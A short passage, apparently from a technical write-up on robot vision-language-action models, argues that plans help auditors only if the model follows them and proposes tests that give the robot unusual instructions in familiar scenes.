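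A plan given to a VLA is useful to an auditor only to the extent that the VLA follows it. Ordinary success rates don't measure this well, because the planned step is often the one the VLA would have taken without the plan. The four-block game was a better test because the planned first move differed from the VLA's usual one. Developers could build more tests like it by giving the robot an unusual instruction in a familiar scene and counting how often it follows the instruction.
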